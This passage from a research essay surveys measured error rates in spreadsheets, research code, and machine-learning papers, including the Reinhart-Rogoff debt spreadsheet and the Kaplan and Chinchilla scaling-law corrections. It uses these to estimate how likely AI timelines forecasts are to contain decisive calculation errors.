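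The errors were very unevenly spread, with 66 of the 117 in just two files. Counting by file gives a better idea of how many models had a serious problem:

| Worst error in the file | Files (of 25) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed error | 16 | 64% |
| Changed at least one number | 11 | 44% |
| Changed a number by more than 10% | 8 | 32% |
| Changed a number by more than 100% | 4 | 16% |

The number of errors in a file was a poor predictor of their size. The file with the most errors, 44, had a maximum change of 39%, while a file with four errors had a maximum change of 417%.

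About 16% of the errors were decisive if a change of 10% or more counts as decisive, and about 3% were if only a change of more than 100% counts. The 16% is close to the 15% used in the worked example of a 100-step model. Neither threshold is a good substitute for knowing the decision. In one file the largest error was 3.6%, but that came to $13.9 million. When nothing else in the file depended on a wrong cell, the researchers measured the change in that cell, so some of the large percentages may concern numbers that nobody used.

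The effect of a 10% error also depends on where it occurs. In the compute sketch that put a capability in late 2032, raising the compute requirement by 10% delays the date by three weeks. Raising the yearly growth factor by 10%, from 5 to 5.5, brings the date forward by almost four months. Neither error would matter to the legislature with a law due in January 2032, but either could reverse a cost-benefit result already close to break-even.

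The developers were fairly unconcerned about the errors. Some had known that a formula wasn't quite right but thought the answer was good enough, and others said that nobody used the result any more. Powell and colleagues conclude that few of the spreadsheets had errors that, in their developers' view, made the files useless. They add that the developers could be wrong about how accurate their files need to be. Developers also have a reason to play down their mistakes, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the measured changes.

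All five files from one small consulting company were free of errors. Powell and colleagues describe them as thoughtfully designed, well documented and easy to understand. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, calculates that if 25% of corporate spreadsheets are free of errors, the chance of a firm producing five clean ones by luck is about 0.1%. Among the other firms' files, 45% had no errors that change a number, and at that rate the chance of five such files is 1.8%. But Croll singled out this firm after seeing the results. The chance that at least one of five firms would do so well is about 0.5% for files with no errors at all and 9% for files with no errors that change a number, so luck is still an unlikely explanation for the complete absence of errors.

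Croll infers that the firm tested its files repeatedly, cell by cell, though nobody observed this. Good practice doesn't seem to depend on the stakes. One of the best files in the study was a rota for doctors and nurses, where a mistake would have been easy to spot and fix. A financial firm's calculations of tax liabilities running to billions of dollars were among the most error-prone.

The few other measurements of impact support the same conclusion. The errors that Hicks's team found changed the results by 1.2%, and Lukasik found a 16% error in one of his two files. Clermont, Hanin and Mittermeir (2002), in *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context*, examined three large workbooks at an international company and found errors in 3.03% of the non-empty cells. Only about 13% of those cells gave a wrong number at the time. The others contained faults that could produce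 one later, and the auditors found no hugely wrong results.

Much larger collections exist, but researchers can't easily use them to measure error rates. The best known is a set of files from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, which became available through legal proceedings. Panko cites a count by Hermans and Murphy-Hill of 9,120 Enron spreadsheets with formulas, containing about 20 million formula cells, or about 2,200 per file. If Enron's staff made mistakes at the rate found in the 50-file audit, about one per 560 formulas, an average file would contain about four errors. Researchers can scan such a collection for features, as *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas* (2018) did with Enron's files and another large set. But to tell whether a formula is wrong, they need to know what its author wanted it to do, and Pryor notes that most spreadsheets have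 no specification to check them against.

### From wrong spreadsheets to wrong decisions

Only some spreadsheet errors lead to wrong decisions. *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann, 2005) is based on interviews with 45 executives and senior staff in companies, charities and government. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors, and most could describe cases where an error led directly to a loss or a bad decision. One large charity had relied on a faulty worksheet for several years, affecting contracts worth about $10 million.

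Of the 44 people whose answers the interviewers could classify, 25 thought spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions. Another 10 used spreadsheets to inform decisions but weren't particularly worried, and 9 didn't use them very directly for decisions. Those who weren't worried tended to say that people make the decisions with the spreadsheet as only one input, and that an experienced manager would notice a badly wrong figure. This was a convenience sample, and people may not remember or admit their worst mistakes.

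Almost everyone (96%) relied on checking whether the final figures seemed reasonable, which can miss large errors. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by luck, the night before a board presentation. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which left out a significant part of the analysis, and the result had already passed several such checks. At least eight people said important spreadsheets sometimes got less review than ordinary ones, because they were urgent or confidential, or because a senior executive had built them alone.

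Judging whether a figure is reasonable requires knowing roughly what it should be. A manager can compare this year's budget with last year's, but someone forecasting when AI will reach a new level of ability has nothing similar to compare with, so a wrong date can look plausible. The reassurance these managers took from experience therefore probably doesn't carry over to timelines models.

### How often people make errors

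Auditors of a working spreadsheet can't tell how many errors they have missed. Researchers avoid this in experiments by giving people a written problem with a known solution and comparing each spreadsheet with that solution. Panko collected 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone on a variety of tasks, and found that 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Programmers' error rates are similar, ranging from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code in four large sets of software inspections.

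One standard exercise is to price a bid for building a wall. Panko and Sprague designed it to be simple and to require almost no specialist knowledge, but 35% of the undergraduates who tried it made at least one error. In a group of business students with considerable spreadsheet experience, 24% made at least one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Over half of the errors on this task were omissions. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, which is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Anyone who forgets the second crew member gets 24 hours and halves the labour cost, with a formula that looks sensible. Panko blames the unusually high share of omissions on the task's wording. In an experiment with a different task, 31% of errors were omissions, 45% were logic errors and 23% were slips such as typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell.

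Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets. Teams often build working spreadsheets over a long period, and people use them repeatedly, so they have chances to notice mistakes. In most experiments, students build a small spreadsheet and never use it. This could explain why the laboratory rate is two to four times the rate in the 50-file audit, although the auditors must also have missed some errors.

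People underestimate how often they make errors. In one experiment by Panko and Featherman, students estimated an average 18% chance (median 10%) that their own spreadsheet contained an error, but 86% of the spreadsheets had one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch and have no way of noticing the rest. A modeller's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of errors.

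### How often people find errors

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. The average detection rate in Panko's nine experiments was 60%, but the rate varied widely between errors. In one of these experiments, by Anderson, experienced developers searched a spreadsheet with 14 errors, and nobody found them all. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors. Half the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%.

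Several things that should help people find spreadsheet errors made little difference. Galletta and colleagues found that experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than others but didn't find more errors, and that people who could see the formulas did no better than people who saw only the numbers. When Purser and Chadwick gave participants a classification of error types before a second search, they noticed more bad practices but fewer wrong numbers.

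People who use a spreadsheet model don't reliably correct its errors. Teo and Tan had people build a spreadsheet and then change some of its inputs to answer what-if questions. Only 13 of the 70 participants corrected any of their errors, and people introduced many new ones while making the changes.

In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, individuals found about a third of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups found about two-thirds. Group members seem mostly to have pooled the errors each had already found alone, which fits the arithmetic. If three people each have an independent one-in-three chance of spotting an error, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%. The same calculation gives only 27% for a subtle error that each person has a 10% chance of noticing, so adding inspectors works well for ordinary errors but poorly for subtle ones.

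Working in groups may help even more when people build a model. In another of Panko and Halverson's experiments, 86% of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of groups of three, and the cell error rate fell from 4.6% to 1.0%. But only 15 groups took part, and the benefit was smaller in an earlier experiment, where 79% of individuals, 78% of pairs and 64% of groups of four produced a spreadsheet with an error.

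### AI systems as builders and checkers

Researchers have begun to give the same exercises to AI systems. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave the wall task to about 20 AI models, and 16 worked out the correct bids. This looks slightly better than the students' record, though Thorne checked only the final bids, while Panko's team looked for errors anywhere in the spreadsheet.

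The failures were similar. Two models gave the same wrong bid for a granite wall, £2,683.20 instead of £1,934.40, and two others gave wrong bids within about a pound of each other. If AI models tend to make the same mistakes, a forecaster who asks three of them to check a calculation gets fewer than three independent checks.

Thorne also planted errors for the models to find. In a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 errors, individual models found anywhere from two to all 12. They did much worse on formulas for classifying triangles, which contained four logic errors. The best model earned three of the eight points available for detecting and fixing them, and no model noticed that two of the formulas returned the wrong side of the triangle. For models, as for people, the average detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researcher plants.

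In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a harder test, financial experts inserted errors of ten kinds, including double counting and mismatched units, into complete business workbooks with an average of 21 sheets. The AI models had to find and repair the errors without being told where they were. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, restored about half of the affected cells on average, but got every cell in the workbook right in only 12 of 100 tasks. It restored 87% of the cells affected by sign errors and 45% of those affected by mismatched units. Across the benchmark, it failed most often because it hadn't inspected the workbook thoroughly enough or had changed the wrong cells.

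The 12% figure understates how useful these systems would be as assistants, because a checker that points out half of the errors helps even if it can't repair the whole file. AI checkers can probably do better now, because newer models have replaced the eight tested, which date from early 2026 or before.

### What an audit of formulas leaves out

Nearly all of these rates concern calculation errors. Powell and colleagues knew from the start that an audit could not show whether a spreadsheet's developer had formulated the problem badly or whether people were misusing the results, and they thought such errors might be the most consequential. They also had no practical way to check input data, because most files gave no sources for it.

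Comparing audits with interviews and experiments suggests that audits miss many mistakes. Wrong input data accounted for only six of the 483 mistakes in the 50-file audit, yet the managers interviewed by Caulkins and colleagues mentioned it more than any other problem, and 76% had come across it. Some described analysts who, perhaps without realising it, tried different values for uncertain inputs until the model gave the answer they preferred. Omissions made up 3% of the mistakes in the audit but 31% in the experiment where the researchers knew what the spreadsheet should contain, most likely because auditors rarely notice when something is missing.

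A third of the managers had also encountered errors in a model's assumptions or overall structure. Caulkins and colleagues point out that nobody can detect these errors just by reviewing a spreadsheet's internal logic, because that takes knowledge of the situation being modeled. An auditor could approve every formula in the late-2032 compute forecast without noticing that the largest training run would need more chips than the world could supply. The spreadsheet evidence is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating P(C), the chance that a model's calculations are correct, but it is almost no help in judging whether the model's theory and structure are adequate.

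## Error rates in research code and published papers

Many AI forecasts come from a program that a researcher wrote and published with a paper or blog post. Error rates in other research code might therefore be a better guide to errors in these forecasts than error rates in company spreadsheets.

### How research code differs from a company spreadsheet

Spreadsheets and research programs don't differ clearly in size. An average Enron spreadsheet has about 2,200 formulas, and research programs range from short scripts to packages of several hundred thousand lines. AI forecasting models are mostly small by either standard, so they have fewer places for errors.

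Reuse probably makes errors easier to catch in spreadsheets than in research code. A company may run the same budget file every month for years, so somebody has a chance to notice an odd total. Researchers often write a program to produce the numbers for one paper, and nobody needs to run it again.

Anyone can inspect code that researchers post, while an auditor needs a company's permission to see its files. But many researchers share nothing. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 and found that data were available for only 24%.

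Testing varies just as much. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of these journals have an editor who checks that the code reproduces the results. An AI forecast on a blog gets no such check unless a reader volunteers to do it.

Incentives to avoid errors are probably worse in research than in business. A company loses money when it misprices a bid, but a researcher may lose nothing from a wrong result unless somebody notices, and striking results are easier to publish. Brodeur found an excess of published test statistics just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which disappeared when other teams reanalysed the same data. AI forecasters don't have to meet a significance threshold, though a surprising date probably attracts more readers than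 a dull one.

A timelines model looks more like research code in terms of reuse, openness and incentives. But most research code cleans and analyses a dataset, whereas a timelines model often puts a few dozen estimated inputs through a chain of formulas, as a budget does. The spreadsheet evidence is therefore still relevant, particularly for mistakes in formulas.

### Rerunning published research

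Brodeur's study comes from the Institute for Replication, which recruits researchers to check published work. Teams examined 110 papers from 2022 and 2023, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. Most teams chose their own paper, often from a shortlist of about five, and teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper.

The teams first ran the authors' code on the authors' data and reproduced the published results for 85% of the papers. For the rest, some code or data was missing, or the code failed to run or gave inconsistent results. The teams fixed trivial obstacles such as broken file paths and didn't count them as failures.

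They also checked the code, and found errors that were more than minor in about 25% of the papers. In some, the authors had duplicated observations on a large scale, mislabelled the main treatment variable, or used a different statistical model from the one they described. Not all of these errors affected the conclusions. Brodeur thinks 25% is an underestimate, because teams may have missed errors and only about 30% of the papers came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

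The teams then tried other reasonable ways of doing each analysis, such as changing the sample or the control variables. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The other 28% is a share of estimates rather than papers, and it reflects different analytical choices rather than corrected mistakes, so it doesn't measure how many papers had decisive errors. Nearly every paper lost at least one significant result, but only three of roughly 80 lost all of them. The median effect was 99% of its published size.

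Some teams rewrote the analysis in different statistical software, which is a more direct test for serious coding errors. Of 23 rewrites, three (13%) produced major differences and ten produced minor ones. With so few cases, the true rate of major differences could plausibly be from 3% to 34%.

All of these papers came from journals with strict rules. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, sampled more widely, from 62 journals. Miske and colleagues, who ran this part of SCORE, could test 143 papers. They reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, which usually meant within 15% of the original effect.

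Missing data and code explain much of the shortfall. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that when authors had shared both, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the rates were only 11% and 38%. Even with everything shared, about 9% of papers failed to reproduce even approximately. The New York Times (2026) describes the new results for these papers as completely different from the originals.

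In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no effect or an inconclusive result 24% of the time, and the opposite conclusion 2% of the time. The 26% that didn't match the original conclusion isn't an error rate either, because it measures how much competent analysts disagree about method.

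A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published numbers, but not that it does what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories behind papers written by AI agents. The auditors could reproduce the reported results from 33 of them, but in eight of those 33 the code didn't match the paper's claims. Rerunning a timelines model and getting the same date therefore rules out very few of the ways the model could be wrong.

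### Nine programs given the same data

Comparing programs written independently from the same specification can reveal mistakes that rerunning one of them would repeat. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes a large test of this kind from the early 1990s. It used software for processing seismic data, the recorded echoes that geologists use to work out where oil and gas might be. The companies that wrote this software were rivals and kept their code secret, so they had programmed the same published algorithms independently.

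Hatton and his collaborator Andy Roberts had nine of these packages process the same data. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting. The researchers compared the outputs after each of 14 main steps.

The packages agreed to within 0.001% after the first step, which only converted the data to another format. They differed by around 8% by the fourth step, and by roughly 30% to 100% between the sixth and tenth. By the time a geologist would inspect the results, agreement had fallen from six significant figures to about one, while geologists relied on two or three for some of their conclusions. The nine outputs supported different interpretations of the rock, and Hatton warns that this could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

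Hardware differences can't explain this, because when a single package was tested earlier on different machines, the results agreed to four figures. Several times, the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, who each time found a fault and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. The faults had been there for some time, even though every company had a quality system and a written testing policy. Different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps, so no single package was to blame.

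It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) reproduces a summary of the experiment, according to which disagreement grew by about 1% per 4,000 lines of code. At that rate, two versions of a 2,000-line timelines model would differ by only 0.5%, but an average is a poor guide to the effect of a single mistake. Off-by-one errors, which shift data by one position, were a common fault in the seismic packages. If a similar mistake had put the crossing in the compute sketch a year too late, the correct date would be late 2031 instead of late 2032, and the reporting law due in January 2032 would arrive after the capability.

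The experiment is over thirty years old, and its programs were all in Fortran. Many newer languages catch one of the faults Hatton worried about, using a variable before giving it a value, but they don't catch mistakes such as counting from the wrong year. Seismic processing also applies many operations in sequence to very noisy data, so its errors may grow more than those in a short forecast. Two programs that agree can also both be wrong. Hatton cites earlier research in which programmers working independently made some of the same mistakes.

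### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) counted mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. They counted only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that contradicts a table, not matters of judgement such as experimental design. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find possible mistakes, then used it again to remove false alarms and mark potentially substantive mistakes. This checker found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

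The researchers then reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83%). Some false alarms came from converting PDFs to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign. To find out how many errors the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60% of them.

Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake substantive if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. The checker flagged at least one such mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers, or about 27% of the whole sample. Not all of these mistakes were decisive. One paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100, which could mislead readers without changing any result. In another, an invalid step in a probability argument undermined three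 of the four main theoretical results.

Most of the mistakes did not alter a paper's main conclusions. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classed 76 as substantive and the human reviewers classed 86, but only 62 were classed as substantive by both. The 27% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of papers with a mistake that might matter. The share with a detected mistake that overturns the main claim must be well below that, although the checker will have missed some mistakes.

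The average number of mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices can't fully explain the increase, because the NeurIPS count also rose when the researchers gave the checker only the first ten pages of each paper.

Error counts from AI models mean little without human confirmation. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three AI models judged that most of the published articles they read contained "clear errors", but the number depended much more on the model than on the journal. People have also found high error rates, at least in one small field. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) mentions an earlier audit by the same researchers that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers (45%).

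No known study repeats Bianchi and colleagues' count for 2026 papers. Their checker read only the text of papers, but several newer projects compare the text with the code. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists 238 contradictions between the two. In one, the paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but the code uses 0.001. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step. Nobody has confirmed all 238 contradictions by hand or measured how much they affect the results, so they don't give an error rate. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that AI-assisted audits at two machine learning conferences led authors to correct their papers or code. It also warns that an auditor's mistakes can make sound results look wrong.

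AI checkers, like human auditors, have trouble noticing when something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

### Which error mattered in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper

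In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth in rich countries averaged about 3% a year when public debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when debt was higher. Politicians cited the finding to argue for cutting public spending. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth cited in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013.

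Herndon, Ash and Pollin could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result from the data the two economists had made public. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet, and eleven days later the three posted a critique, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013). They had found that a formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, leaving out five countries.

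This slip got much of the attention, but Herndon and colleagues had two other objections. One was that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded the years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The other was that they gave every country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the 90% line. Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth above that line with each combination of the three problems:

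| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal country weights | 1.9% |
| Slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Slip and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A small copying error accounts for the remaining 0.1 points. The spreadsheet error lowers the growth figure by 0.3 points, whether it occurs alone or is added to the other two problems. If Reinhart and Rogoff had corrected only the spreadsheet error, they would still have reported a collapse in growth, from about 3% to 0.3%.

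The excluded years and the equal weights also lowered the overall average by 0.3 points each on their own, but together they lowered it by 1.9 because of New Zealand. Without 1946 to 1949, New Zealand had only one year above the line, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Equal weighting made that year count as much as Britain's 19 years. With the slip corrected, the averages for the eight remaining countries sum to 2.4, so the overall average is 2.4 ÷ 8 = 0.3%. Restoring New Zealand's four missing years raises its average from −7.6% to 2.6%, and the overall average becomes (2.4 + 10.2) ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6%.

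Testing the three problems one at a time would have made them seem equally important. A sensitivity analysis of an AI forecasting model can mislead in the same way if it changes only one input at a time, because two assumptions that each have little effect alone may together move the forecast date by years.

Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the spreadsheet error but rejected the other two criticisms, about weighting and excluded data, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. The weighting is partly a matter of judgement. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 consecutive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere, because neighbouring years tend to be alike. The exclusions are harder to defend, because Reinhart and Rogoff kept the United States in the sample for the same four post-war years, and its economy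 shrank in three of them.

Reinhart and Rogoff also replied that they relied more on medians than on averages. Their published median growth rate fell from 2.9% to 1.6% above the 90% debt threshold. When they restored the missing data but kept their own weighting, it fell only to 2.5%. The missing data therefore accounted for 0.9 points of the 1.3-point drop, even by the measure they preferred.

Whether these errors were decisive depends on what a politician took from the paper. The corrected averages don't support a sudden collapse in growth when debt reaches 90% of GDP, but growth was still lower above that level, at 2.2% against 3.2%. Neither version shows that debt caused the slower growth, because a recession also raises debt as a share of GDP.

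### What carries over to AI models

The rates for calculation errors apply best to AI models. About a quarter of the papers in Brodeur's study had a real coding error, despite the journals' rules. Major numerical differences were less common, at 13% of the rewrites and 9% of the SCORE papers with shared data and code. Those figures are close to the 14% chance of a decisive error in the worked example of a 100-step model. The match is partly luck, because a large change in a number isn't always decisive and some reruns fail for other reasons. Still, roughly 10% to 15% is a reasonable starting guess for the chance that an AI model with published code contains a decisive calculation error, before anyone has examined it closely.

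The share of conclusions that survive correction is harder to apply to AI forecasts. An economics paper usually reports many estimates, and an error in one may leave the others intact. A timelines model often has one headline date that depends on nearly every step, so an error is more likely to affect it. However, a small correction can change whether an estimate is statistically significant, while the same correction might move a date by only a few weeks.

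Duplicated observations and mislabelled variables are a risk for models fitted to measurements, such as scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to its size and training. They matter much less for simulations whose inputs are mostly educated guesses. The disagreement among SCORE's analysts is more relevant to those simulations. If competent people with the same data reach a different conclusion about a quarter of the time, modellers who must also guess their inputs will probably disagree more often.

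All these checks used existing data. When SCORE's teams repeated 164 studies with new data, 49% gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Social scientists can often arrange such a test within months by recruiting more people or running another survey, but someone who has forecast an AI capability for 2032 may have to wait years to test the forecast.

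## Re-analyses of scaling laws and AI capability measurements

Anyone with the data can check the measurements that go into an AI forecast. Researchers have re-examined two kinds that forecasters rely on heavily, scaling laws and METR's time horizons, and found mistakes in both. One mistake led AI developers to build models of the wrong size, and another moved a forecast by about ten years, but most changed estimates only slightly.

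### How Kaplan and Chinchilla divided compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law relates the loss, L, to the number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and the number of training tokens, D. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

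E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget a bigger model means less data. The best model size grows as the power a of the compute budget, and the best amount of data grows as the power 1 − a. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan put a at 0.88, or 0.73 after an adjustment. In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann put it at about 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, an exponent of 0.88 means a model 58 times as big with 1.7 times as much data, while 0.5 means increasing both tenfold.

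The gap grows with scale. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the same compute budget, even Kaplan's adjusted law gives an optimum of about 816 billion parameters and only 0.15 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute.

The error in Kaplan's scaling law was decisive because developers were using the law to decide how large a model to train, and the correction changed the recommended size. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

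### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann's team suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much. For two years this was the only published explanation.

Porian and colleagues tested it with more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one feature of the set-up after another and estimated the exponent each time:

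| Set-up | Exponent, first dataset | Exponent, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer instead, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal calculations into a prediction of the next token. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting compute, which understated the total by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and 90% for the smallest.

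Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models would have done best with about that much data or less in total, so they had to train for longer than was ideal to finish the warmup.

Kaplan's team processed so much text before each parameter update that small models got only a few hundred updates during training. They noticed this problem themselves and tried to correct for it with an adjusted exponent of 0.73.

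Hoffmann's team had the right exponent but was wrong to attribute its difference from Kaplan's to learning-rate decay. Decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.5 without it. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributed independently, because the effect of a correction may depend on which ones came before it, as it did with the three problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper.

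All three causes distorted the results for small models much more than for large ones. This is a serious problem because researchers fit scaling laws to cheap small models and extrapolate them to expensive large ones. An error that affects every model by the same percentage only shifts the fitted line up or down, but an error concentrated at one end changes its slope, so the mistake grows with the distance of the extrapolation.

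In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's Chinchilla paper disagree with a standard formula for all 50 models listed, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Refitting the scaling law with the standard counts made no real difference, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

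They then deliberately corrupted the parameter counts. When they multiplied every count by the same number, the recommended ratio changed but still stayed constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count was more harmful, because 40 million extra parameters nearly double the smallest model but hardly affect the largest. Across the range they tested, α went from 0.20 to 0.48, and the recommended ratio began to vary with the compute budget. Kaplan made roughly this kind of error by omitting the last layer.

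### Epoch AI's replication of Chinchilla

Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data, trained models of various sizes within fixed compute budgets, and fitted the full formula for L(N, D) to the results of over 400 training runs. The first two methods supported the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the team used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula implied a ratio of about 70.

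Researchers at Epoch AI looked into the inconsistency. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the runs from a chart in the paper. They worked out each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

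| | E | α | β | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's fit | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.454 | about 70 |
| Epoch AI's fit | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | about 20 |

Hoffmann's team also reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch AI's interval, based on 240 training runs, was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

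One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then explained that the program that fitted the formula had stopped before it reached the best fit. The program tries out parameter values and stops once further improvements become very small. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The program also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting point and looked extremely precise.

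Rounding caused a second problem. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the more exact value was 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term too large by (10¹¹)^0.0049 − 1 ≈ 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues learned of the rounding and the early stop only after publishing the first version of their replication. Rounding explained most of the poor fit they had seen, and the early stop explained the ratio of 70.

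The early stop didn't affect the design of Chinchilla, because DeepMind had followed the other two methods. But other people used the published formula, including in a forecast. In 2023 Epoch AI built a timelines model called the Direct Approach, which estimates when a language model could write scientific text that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. It uses a scaling law to calculate how much compute this would take.

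In *Now THIS is forecasting*, the research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch AI's code with both sets of values. The corrected values moved the median arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) from 2054 to 2044 and lowered the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. The main reason is probably the larger β. A thousandfold increase in data divides the data term by 7 under Hoffmann's fit and by 12.5 under Epoch AI's, so the model needs less compute to get close to human text.

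This error was decisive for some users. Correcting the scaling law raised the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 43% to 62%, which would change any plan that depends on whether it is more likely than not by then. The ten-year shift is only a rough guide, because the code used different assumptions from Epoch AI's public version of the model, which had a median of 2033. The public version was also very sensitive to guesses. Its median moved to 2057 when Convergence Analysis raised the standard from fooling a judge over the length of one paper to the length of ten. Even with the correction, the forecast depended at least as much on judgement as on the scaling law.

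The replication contained a mistake too. To convert the height of a dot into a model size, Besiroglu and colleagues needed the exact positions of the labels on the chart's axis, and they estimated some of these from the height of the lettering. The Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes extracting the same data from the original PDF and getting model sizes about 10% different. Part of the difference came from the blogger's own error, because he had read a line at 39.55 billion parameters as 40 billion. But some of the replication's label positions also didn't fit a logarithmic axis.

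Correcting the replication's estimates lowered α from 0.35 to 0.33 and left β at 0.37, with all changes within about one standard error. The version dated 16 May 2024 adds an explanation of the early stop but still has the uncorrected estimates, which does little harm. The remaining uncertainty is far larger than these changes. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the corrected law is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

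### Bias in Chinchilla's second method

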